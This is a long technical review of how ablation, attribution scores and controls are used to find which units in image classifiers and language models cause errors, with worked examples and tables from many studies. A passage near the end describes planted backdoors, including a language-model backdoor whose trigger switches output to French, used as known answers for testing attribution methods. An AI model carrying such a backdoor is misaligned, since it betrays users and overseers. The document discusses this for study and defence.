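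Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer that question. This approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods. For internal units, the approach means actually doing the swap or ablation. Attribution scores are still useful for choosing which filters to test first.

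## When several units share or take over the work

Testing units one at a time can miss the cause of an error when two units do the same job. Suppose the bird classifier has two water filters, w1 and w2, instead of u1. Both have an activation of 1 on the lake picture and 0 on the forest picture. A later unit combines them and adds 3 points to the "waterbird" logit, as u1 did, so the landbird's margin is still −1.5. This later unit might output 3 times the larger of the two activations, so that either filter is enough, or 3 times the smaller, so that both must be active.

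| Drop in the "waterbird" logit on the lake picture | 3 × the larger | 3 × the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Removing w1 alone | 0 | 3 |
| Removing w2 alone | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of these two effects | 0 | 6 |
| Removing both | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of each filter | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the later unit uses the larger activation, removing either filter alone changes nothing, but removing both corrects the label. Someone who tested only single units would wrongly conclude that neither filter contributes to the error. If the later unit uses the smaller activation, removing either filter corrects the label, and the two effects add up to 6 points, although the filters together supply only 3.

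Shapley values always add up to the filters' combined effect, but here each filter's value is 1.5 in both cases. In the case that uses the larger activation, a filter adds 3 points if we switch it on first and nothing if we switch it on second. In the case that uses the smaller activation, the reverse is true. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so we can't tell from it whether correcting the label requires removing one filter or both.

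Copying one filter's lake activation into the forest run distinguishes the two cases without testing pairs, because the copy adds 3 points only if the later unit uses the larger activation. This test fails if there are three filters and any two are enough, because neither removing one filter's activation from the lake run nor copying one into the forest run changes anything.

### Testing pairs and groups

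The interaction between two units is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. For the water filters, it is +3 with the larger activation and −3 with the smaller. A positive interaction suggests that each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. A negative interaction suggests that the output requires both units, or that one unit passes its signal through the other.

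The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of units. A layer of 20 units has 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets, and the filters of a ResNet-50 form about 2 trillion triplets. Testing one triplet fully takes seven ablations: each unit alone, each pair, and all three together. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ran all seven for only eight triplets of internal features, in a model of gene activity in cells.

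The same paper uses "redundancy" to describe 20 pairs of features from a companion study. In every pair, removing both features had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the water filter example, this pattern appears when the output needs both filters. Other researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite result, so the joint and single effects are more useful to a reader than the label.

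Testing only a shortlist of pairs saves time, but single-unit effects can't be used to choose the shortlist, because w1 and w2 may both score zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead removes the units already found, scores all the others again, and ranks them by how much their effects have grown. With w1 removed, the effect of removing w2 rises from 0 to 3. Each round requires only one more sweep through the units. In GPT-2-small, adding the backups found this way to an incomplete list of components lowered the paper's measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

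However, the method depends on finding a first unit to remove. If w1 and w2 are perfect substitutes, the first sweep finds neither. The search then has to start with a larger group, such as all the filters in a layer, and narrow it down. Ablating a group of any size takes one run per picture, but the result doesn't show which members matter, and removing more units also increases the general damage to the classifier.

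### Redundancy in trained networks

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested pairs of units in a network small enough to make this easy. It recognised handwritten digits with 94.64% accuracy and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 alone lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing unit 6 alone lowered it by only 1.4. The strongest interaction was between units 4 and 16. For one of the pairs they tested, the network classified more than half of the sixes correctly with either unit removed but misclassified them with both removed.

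Removing two units together can also correct more errors than the separate removals would suggest. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16. A search for harmful units that tested them one at a time would have underestimated the benefit to fives of removing this pair, although removing it also greatly reduced accuracy on other digits.

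When removing a pair did more damage than the two single removals added together, Meyes and colleagues took this as evidence that the two units redundantly represent the same features. A simpler possibility is that neither unit stands in for the other and their effects on the margin add up exactly, but accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero. Suppose a picture has a margin of +1.0 and two units each contribute 0.7 to it. Removing either leaves +0.3, so the label is still correct, but removing both leaves −0.4, so the label is wrong. Comparing margins instead of labels would show whether this happened.

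The same question arises in a much larger study. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, a picture of a recoloured object such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The correct answer is red, but the models often answered blue. Using only questions that a model got right, the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. Heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and each moves its own information between positions. The researchers set a group of heads to zero, then one head at a time, and counted how often the answer switched to the colour in the picture.

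| Model | Heads in the group | Answers changed by removing the group | Answers changed by the strongest single head | Share of the group's changes that no single head could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% | 85.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, testing heads one at a time would have revealed no cause for most of the answers that the group controls. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the same method would have revealed much of the cause. The amount missed by testing units one at a time therefore varies a lot between networks, even on the same task.

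The 85.5% could arise even if the heads in Qwen-VL 7B don't replace one another. Removing a single head still reduced the correct answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. If a correct answer leads by 2.0 logits and each of the 21 heads contributes 0.3, removing one head can't change the answer but removing all of them can, even with no redundancy. Lietzow and colleagues describe the heads as making partial contributions, which fits this reading, although they also call the answers that no single head could change "compensated".

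Two units can also hold the same information without the network being able to use either one as a substitute. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measured how much information about the correct class disappears with one neuron. For neuron i in a layer, they computed

vᵢ = I(Xᵢ ; Y | all other neurons in the layer) / I(all neurons in the layer ; Y),

where Y is the class, Xᵢ the neuron's activation, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If three neurons are exact copies, each has a v of 0, because the other two reveal everything it does. If the class depends on whether an odd number of the three are on, each has a v of 1, because losing any one of them leaves no information.

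In a digit classifier with five neurons per layer, v predicted the damage from removing a neuron fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). But it gives only a lower limit on the damage because, as Gutknecht and colleagues explain, the later layers have fixed weights and may not be able to use the information in the remaining neurons. Removing a single neuron lowered accuracy by 2.8% to 16.9% on average, but by less than 0.3% when they trained a layer with one random neuron switched off at each step. So even if a second filter contains all the information in a water filter, removing the water filter may still correct the landbird's label, and one has to run the ablation to find out.

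### Compensation within a single run

In the cases so far, the remaining units kept doing what they did before. In some networks, removing a unit changes what the others do in a way that partly offsets the removal. This is called compensation, or self-repair, and it happens within a single run of the network, without any learning.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early case in GPT-2-small, using sentences the model must complete with the name of the person who received something. Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. If those heads are removed, others that don't normally copy the name start doing so. The paper calls these "backup" heads.

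McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. After they ablated one attention layer, a slightly later one contributed more to the original answer. The model was trained without dropout, which could otherwise have explained this. They also found that some later layers, which normally reduce the answer's logit, reduced it less after the ablation.

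Reduced opposition can look like repair even if nothing takes over the missing unit's job. Suppose an early unit adds 3.0 to a logit, and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 2.1. Zeroing the early unit removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.9. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use an example like this and measure compensation as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated unit's direct effect.

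A unit's direct effect is what it adds to the logit without going through other units. Here the formula gives −0.9 − (−3.0) = 2.1.

Several language models often compensated for the removal of individual attention heads on ordinary text, but usually incompletely. The compensation varied so much from word to word that removing a head sometimes raised the correct word's logit. One of the two causes identified was reduced opposition from small sets of neurons, and these sets changed with the text. In one model, each neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most in at most 16% of the cases examined.

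The other cause was layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so everything else gets larger. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling matters less for a study of errors because, apart from constant terms, rescaling the final layer multiplies all the logits by the same factor. This can change the size of the margin but not which class has the highest logit. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers after training, so an ablation doesn't cause this rescaling.

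Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even with nothing removed, a layer tended to partly cancel what the previous layer had just added to the model's activations in five of seven language model families. When they strengthened or weakened the earlier layer's contribution, the cancellation grew or shrank almost in proportion. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so this pattern between whole layers can't explain the backup heads found there.

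### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a single explanation for compensation. They argue that researchers have misread compensation because an ablation gives only one point on a curve. One point isn't enough to tell whether a unit switches on when another fails or was responding in proportion all along.

They therefore put all the possible replacement values for a unit on one scale. Take a matched pair of inputs, let m be the midpoint between the unit's two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the counterfactual minus its activation on the original. Setting the unit to a value v is then a dose of

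λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two inputs, and −1 is a full activation swap. For the original water unit u1, whose activation is 2.0 over the lake and 0.2 in the forest, m is 1.1 and Δ is −1.8.

| Replacement for u1 | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Another picture with water | 2.2 | +1.22 |
| None | 2.0 | +1 |
| Average over all pictures | 1.2 | +0.11 |
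| Same bird over land | 0.2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.22 |

The landbird's label becomes correct below a dose of −0.11. Replacing u1 with its average did not correct the label because the dose was slightly too weak, while setting u1 to zero changed it more than changing the background did. The dose produced by a fixed replacement value also depends on the pair of pictures. If the second picture showed a nearly identical lake with u1 at 1.98, setting u1 to zero would be a dose of −199.

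Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the core neurons' dose and measured the contribution of each later unit r, meaning how much of the correct answer's lead disappeared when they gave r its activation from the partner statement. Between doses of +1 and −1, this contribution followed a straight line:

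E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

Here own_r is the contribution at dose 0 and γ_r is the slope. As the core's signal weakens, a unit with a negative slope (a "counterweight") contributes more to the correct answer, and a unit with a positive slope (a "relay") contributes less.

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The lines held only between −1 and +1 because the response levelled off at stronger doses. Units whose incoming weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73), which suggests that the connection is part of the trained network and not a product of the experiment.

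Their main claim is that the opposition exists before any ablation. In each intact model, the counterweight they highlight already worked against the correct answer. Weakening the core reduced this opposition and eventually turned it into support. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the counterweight's contribution rise and conclude that it had begun compensating for the ablation.

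A straight line doesn't establish this claim by itself. In the example of the two water filters, if w2 is in a later layer and the output is 3 times the larger activation, the contribution of w2 to the "waterbird" logit rises in a straight line from 0 to 3 as we lower w1 from 1 to 0. By the definition above, w2 is a counterweight, but in the intact network it was only a backup and didn't oppose anything. If w2 were at 0.5, its contribution would stay at 0 until w1 fell below 0.5 and then rise, so the curve would have a kink. The evidence for earlier opposition is therefore the four highlighted units' negative contribution at a dose of +1, not the slope.

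The account also conflicts with that of Rushing and Nanda, who thought self-repair unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Some of the noise they saw could come from replacing a head's activation with one from random text, which gives a different dose each time. But the findings on layer normalisation also differ. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures may be right, because the percentages have different denominators, and because removing a head usually makes the overall signal smaller, while swapping in the activation from an opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

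The dose law comes from one true-or-false task and a follow-up on GPT-2-small's name-copying circuit, where seven of the ten heads within reach fit it. The researchers chose the 81 units because the units' weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of counterweights could be different elsewhere. None of these studies tested the law on an image classifier. Results there might differ, since Patrawala and colleagues cite work on vision transformers in which layers reinforced each other. Compensation does occur in at least one vision model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in MambaVision depended on what the removed blocks computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

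The experiment is easy to repeat on a misclassified picture by moving the suspected unit from its lake value to its forest value in steps and recording what each later unit contributes to the margin. It also helps to run the ablation twice, once with the later units held at their original activations to measure the suspected unit's direct contribution, and once with them free to respond to see whether removing the unit corrects the label. If the later units compensate and keep the landbird labelled "waterbird", the suspected unit wasn't necessary for the error, however large its direct contribution.

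### Units that retraining can replace

Retraining gives a network a different way to make up for a missing part, because the remaining weights can change. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the filters in one of the two most important layers of VGG-19 and then retrained the layers after it. A single pass through the training data brought top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring, to within one percentage point of its original level. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within four points of the original.

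A July 2026 study, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked all the individual weights of LeNet, a small early network, and of two ResNets by size and divided them into tenths. It then set one tenth at a time to zero and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The networks largely recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. The abstract gives the lasting loss from removing that tenth as 10% to 20%, but the results section reports that both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

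In the ResNets, most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. The paper acknowledges that removing the largest weights also takes away much of the network's capacity, so the failure to recover may not mean those particular weights were irreplaceable. The number of weights removed can't fully explain the failure, since each tenth of the weights contains the same number. The paper doesn't estimate how much the results vary between runs.

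A weight's size was also a poor guide to how much the trained network depended on it. Only about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that reduced accuracy most when removed individually, compared with 10% expected by chance. According to the paper, the effect of removing one weight from the ResNets is close to noise, which would lower the overlap even if size and importance were closely related.

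A unit can be responsible for an error even if retraining fully replaces it. Suppose we delete u1 and retrain the bird classifier on the same photographs. Another unit will probably learn to detect water, because water still predicts the label, and the network will again classify the landbird over the lake as a waterbird. But u1 was still responsible for the original network's mistake. Conversely, a first-layer weight that every picture depends on may be impossible to replace and yet explain nothing about why this landbird was misclassified when others were not.

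## Checking an attribution against controls and known answers

Ablating a unit can change a label for reasons unrelated to what the unit computes. For example, any disturbance of the same size at the same point in the network might have changed it too. The list of responsible units may also depend on which pictures the investigator collected, or on quirks of the scoring method. Controls can expose these problems, but showing that a method picks the right units requires testing it on a network where those units are already known.

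### Disturbances of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applies such a control to whole blocks, the parts of an image classifier that mix information between positions in the picture. MambaVision has two kinds: attention blocks, and Mamba blocks, which scan the positions in sequence. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ adds the change

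Δ = x̄ − x

to the running total that the network carries from layer to layer. For the control, the researchers add the same numbers in a different order. They shuffle Δ across the output's channels, using one fixed shuffle for all pictures. The shuffled change is exactly as large as the real one and enters at the same point, but it no longer matches what the block computed. A second control keeps every number in its own channel and flips the signs of about half of them. Both are called size-matched nulls.

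The "content effect" is the extra accuracy that the real ablation costs:

C = accuracy with the shuffled change − accuracy with the real ablation.

The researchers measured C on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaging over ten shuffles per block. They also tested two transformers that have only attention blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. All figures in the table except those in the last column are percentage points of accuracy.

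| Network | Average loss from ablating one block | Largest C with the real ablation worse | Largest C with the null worse | Blocks with a significant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 1 of 12 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +1.0 | −1.25 | 8 of 12 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | +4.2 | −8.7 | 7 of 12 |

In MambaVision-T, ablating one attention block causes a drop of 1.13 points, the largest for any block, but the shuffled change causes a drop of 1.29 points. The block's high ablation score therefore shows mainly that the network is fragile at that depth. Across the 12 blocks, C averages −0.016, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The results for the other two networks show that the test can detect when a block's content matters.

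MambaVision-T's tiny content effects come partly from its tiny losses, since a block with a loss of 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. The ratio of the typical content effect to the typical loss was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so MambaVision-T is similar to Swin-T by this relative measure.

The −8.7 comes from DeiT-Small's first layer, where the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels where values are normally small, which may do more harm than the ablation. A large negative C can therefore result from a flaw in the control. One shuffle also isn't enough, since for Swin-T's first block a single shuffle gave a C of +1.65 and ten gave +0.32.

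These results are for ordinary pictures, most of which the networks classify correctly. When the researchers added random noise to 10,000 pictures, ablating one early Mamba block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its null control did, although the two drops had been nearly equal on clean pictures. For the attention block that had looked most important, the null control lowered accuracy on the noisy pictures by 4.0 points more than the ablation did. Results from ordinary pictures may therefore not hold for misclassified ones, so someone studying errors should run the control on the misclassified pictures.

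MambaVision-T lost 20.6 points when all six of its attention blocks were ablated at once, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block separately. Across three sizes of MambaVision and both kinds of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Some of the extra loss arises because aligned disturbances add together. To control for this, the researchers applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the alignment. The shuffle caused a loss of 7.8 points, so most of the 20.6 depended on what the blocks compute. An investigator who tested only single blocks would have concluded that their content hardly matters. For pairs of neighbouring attention blocks, however, the aligned control reproduced most of the extra loss.

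A neuron outputs only one number, so its output can't be shuffled the way a block's hundreds of channels can. But its outgoing weights spread that number over the next layer, and one can shuffle the resulting changes there. Zeroing u1, the water-texture unit, removes 3.0 from the "waterbird" logit and raises the landbird's margin from −1.5 to +1.5. The matched control removes 3.0 from the "landbird" logit instead, which lowers the margin to −4.5, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the correction. For u4, the any-bird unit, the ablation and the control are identical because u4 contributes equally to both logits. For a convolutional filter, one could add the change in its output map to the map of a randomly chosen filter in the same layer.

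A study of errors should compare the share of mistakes corrected by the ablation and by its matched control, because indiscriminate damage will correct some mistakes by accident. If ablating a filter corrects 30% of the mistakes and the control corrects 25%, the filter's content accounts for only about 5 percentage points. The control matches only the size and location of the change. Later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others, and that sensitivity also counts towards C.

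### Random units

The simplest control repeats the experiment with randomly chosen units. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran this control on five language models. Each prompt contained a record with a website's name and its IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. After finding the attention heads that mattered most, they ablated each dimension of those heads' outputs, which they call a neuron, and picked the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the right answer. They then tested whether that neuron's activation alone could distinguish these prompts from others.

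The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen copying prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen non-copying prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures for randomly chosen neurons are averages over 20 neurons.

| Model | Best-ranked neuron | Random neuron, same heads | Random neuron, any head | Best-ranked neuron, new data | Whole heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
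| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.654 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.724 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

Qwen3-8B's best neuron scored 0.665, no better than random neurons, which averaged 0.728 with a standard deviation of 0.179. Compared only with guessing, it might have looked like a weak but real detector. In the other four models, the chosen neuron beat both guessing and random neurons, but three of those four fell to about 0.5 or below on records from a different source.

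Kadir and colleagues chose the neurons by ablation but compared them by how well they detect a kind of prompt. A neuron can affect the answer without being a good detector, so Qwen3-8B's best neuron may still matter causally. Comparing its ablation effect with those of random neurons would show whether it does.

Detectors built on the top 20 heads had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out prompts, but they also flagged every question asked without a record to copy from, so they were responding to the question's wording. With a stricter selection of heads, the detectors for the three Qwen models no longer made this mistake, but those for both Gemma models still made it every time. The held-out AUC did not reveal the problem, because it was 1.000 throughout.

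Random units can also be too weak a control. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that work together. One group of six makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing it changed most predictions after "an" substantially, while removing six random neurons left most nearly unchanged. But the six layers involved contain 86,016 neurons, most of which probably do little after any given word, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the group's role.

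Their other baseline is much stricter. They swapped neurons between the discovered groups within each layer, so each shuffled group kept its size and layers and drew on the same pool of frequently used neurons. They counted a prompt as explained if removing a group changed the prediction, but keeping the group and removing nearly all the other neurons in the tested layers did not. The real groups explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Groups found from the size of activations alone, without gradients, explained between 2.5% and 2.8%, slightly less than the shuffled groups, though they might have looked successful compared with six arbitrary neurons.

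### Stable rankings that are wrong

Researchers often check whether a ranking stays stable when they collect new data, because one that keeps changing is hard to trust. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared stability with a direct test. They scored every row of the weight matrices inside a language model's layers, where each row produces one output dimension. They then zeroed the 30% of rows that a method ranked lowest, which should do little harm, and separately the 30% it ranked highest, which should do a lot of harm.

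Harm here means a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to guessing among 100 equally likely tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

| Score | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 text samples | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% |
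|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size × input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Average of the last two rankings | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong, and the two most stable rankings were also the worst. Ranking rows by average activation gives almost the same order from eight samples as from 128, yet removing the lowest-ranked rows left the model worse than uniform guessing.

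Eswar and colleagues summarise each method by subtracting the third column from the fourth. This gives average activation a large gap of about 791,000, even though the model was useless in both cases, so readers need both columns to interpret the gap.

The most informative control zeroed random rows, with the same number in each layer as the method being tested. When the control matched relevance propagation's layer counts, the model's perplexity was 459, better than the 830 from zeroing the rows that relevance propagation chose. For finding expendable rows in this model, the method's choice of layers was useful, but its choice of rows within them was worse than random. For integrated gradients, the matched control gave 1,301 and the method's own rows gave 98, so its choice of rows clearly mattered.

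Another control averaged the relevance ranking with a shuffled copy of the integrated-gradients ranking, and perplexity fell from 830 to 119. Averaging with the real ranking lowered it to 66, so most of the apparent benefit of combining the two methods did not depend on information from integrated gradients.

All of this concerns rows that matter for predicting text in general, and such a row can have nothing to do with a particular mistake.

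### Five diagnostics for hallucination neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, combined several such checks into a protocol and applied it to Gao and colleagues' H-neurons, small sets of neurons that predict when a language model will answer falsely. They repeated the selection on two models with 4 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The neurons predicted false answers in every case, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97. It was less clear whether these particular neurons were special. The results below are for one model, Gemma 3 4B. "Overlap" between two lists is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in at least one, except in the third row, where it is the share of the original list that reappears.

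| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons that were not selected | Over 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
| Overlap between lists from resampled training data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Overlap with a list made using an L2 penalty instead of L1 | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Silencing the neurons, compared with random ones in the same layers | No difference | Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 |
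| Overlap between lists from different question sets | Near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

The first three results probably have the same cause. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, whereas an L2 penalty divides the weight between them. If two water filters have almost identical activations, a slightly different sample of photographs could change which one an L1 method selects. The selected filter may well be involved in the error, but its place on the list is no evidence that it is more responsible than the other filter.

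Low overlap between lists is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong, and high overlap doesn't show that they are right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar point about sets of components in language models, citing earlier findings that two sets can overlap heavily but differ in how well they reproduce the model's behaviour.

The fifth result is more mixed than its range suggests. The lists for general trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons out of a pool of 348,160, far more than expected by chance, but the lists for biomedical and web-search questions shared none.

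The silencing experiment by Cavus and colleagues only weakly supports their conclusion that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% when they silenced the selected neurons and to 48.2% when they silenced random ones, so silencing random neurons caused a drop more than half as large. Their significance test compared the silenced model with the intact one, not with the random control.

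The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If the neurons cause false answers, silencing them should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. (The judge counted refusals as wrong, so replacing a false answer with a refusal would not change accuracy.) Instead, silencing them lowered accuracy slightly, and so did doubling their activations. General damage to the model would produce small losses in both cases, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not rule it out.

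### Training a network so that the answer is known

In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) built known mechanisms into image classifiers by training them twice. They first trained a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, then copied its weights into a new network and trained that one only to tell odd digits from even ones. The new network should still process a 2 differently from an 8, although both are now labelled "even". For comparison, they trained another network on odd and even from the start. They did the same with CIFAR-10, training first on its ten classes and then to tell animals from objects.

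NeuCEPT selects the neurons that carry the most information about a prediction, then groups pictures by those neurons' activations. If the built-in mechanisms survive, the groups should match the original digits. With y as the original label and c as the group, the measure is

cluster entropy = Σ p(y, c) · log₂(1 / p(y | c)).

The entropy is zero if each group contains a single digit, and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if every group is an even mixture of five digits. In the digit network it was lowest with five groups, the expected number. In the CIFAR-10 network no number of groups stood out as clearly. At the layers tested, NeuCEPT's neurons also consistently distinguished the pretrained network from the one trained only to classify digits as odd or even, while for some other methods the difference stayed around zero.

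We know how the network was trained, but not which neurons are responsible. The second round of training may have partly erased the digit-specific processing, and the comparison network may have learned some of its own, since a 2 and an 8 look different. The measure can also show only that the selected neurons carry information about the digit, not that the network uses that information to answer "even".

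A planted fault comes closer to what a study of errors needs, because it produces actual mistakes and the investigator can switch it on and off. With a backdoor in an image classifier, adding the trigger to a clean picture makes an exact counterfactual pair. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use such pairs as the reference for judging which neurons carry a backdoor. For neuron i, the reference is the average over clean pictures x of

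activation of i on x with the trigger − activation of i on x.

Someone defending a network doesn't know the trigger, so they have to guess which neurons are responsible. One method selects neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, another selects neurons sensitive to adversarial noise, and a third selects neurons with large weights. Iwahana and colleagues report that such guesses often agree poorly with the reference. They instead calculate the smallest change to the last layer's activations that would make the network assign every clean picture to the attacker's class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the calculated changes correlated strongly with the real ones.

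But the reference measures only how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger, and a neuron such as the ripple detector can respond strongly even if it doesn't affect the label. The calculated change avoids this problem because it is built entirely from differences between the classes' weights. So when the two disagree, the reference may be wrong. Swapping each neuron's activation between the clean and triggered pictures would give a better reference.

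Gradient scores can fail on planted faults in the opposite way. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a language-model backdoor in which a trigger switches the output from English to French. The paper scores features, which are recurring patterns extracted from the model's activations, instead of single neurons. In a late layer of the larger model studied, three features ranked among the top 20 by gradient score on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper uses them to show that a late feature can have a high score and help write the French words without controlling whether the backdoor fires. In an image classifier, a unit close to the output might similarly respond to any evidence for "waterbird" and reveal little about where the mistake began.

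### Recovering known neurons

Sometimes an attribution can be checked against neurons that earlier research has identified. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition, including when the model calculates hours, months or days of the week. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a score that takes little compute would pick out the same neurons. For 256 prompts of each kind, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the top answer's log-probability, took the absolute value, averaged the results and listed the 40 highest-scoring neurons.

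| Questions about | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share of the known neurons found | Share of the top 40 already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 61% | 43% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% | 50% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% | 33% |
| Days of the week | 15 | 14 | 93% | 35% |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would be unlikely to include even one of the 28. The score clearly does better than chance. However, the rise from 61% to 93% is partly because the list always has 40 places, and it is easier to fit 15 neurons into it than 28. As the last column shows, the list for weekdays is less accurate than the one for addition.

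The other 20 or more neurons in each list may be false alarms, or they may contribute to the answer in ways the earlier study wasn't designed to find. That study instead found directions in the layer's activations that control the answer, then picked neurons whose output weights align with those directions, so the comparison measures how much the two methods agree. Because the score has no sign, it couldn't have distinguished neurons that support the answer from neurons that oppose it.

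Simulated data can provide a complete known answer to check against, but it is somewhat less realistic. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) generated artificial measurements from gene networks with known connections. Rankings of interactions based on single-component scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the true ranking, compared with 0.79 for estimated Shapley values. According to the paper, the generator encodes the researchers' theoretical assumptions, so the experiment mainly shows that the theory is self-consistent.

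### Benchmarks with built-in circuits

In language-model research, a circuit is a set of components and the connections between them. Tracr, one of the recent benchmarks described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, produces small artificial models whose circuits are known exactly. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 models that are closer to ordinary ones because their weights come from training, which also forces each model to follow a chosen circuit. On these models, an automated search that removes connections one by one recovered the true circuits better than a method that learns which parts to keep, and performed statistically indistinguishably from a method based on integrated gradients. The benchmark is meant as a minimum test because a method that fails on these models is unlikely to succeed on large ones.

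*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten of these models to examine how circuits are scored rather than how they are found. The usual test keeps a circuit running, replaces the signals from everything outside it, and measures how closely the output still matches the intact model's. Bau and colleagues did something similar when they left only 20 filters working in one layer of a scene classifier.

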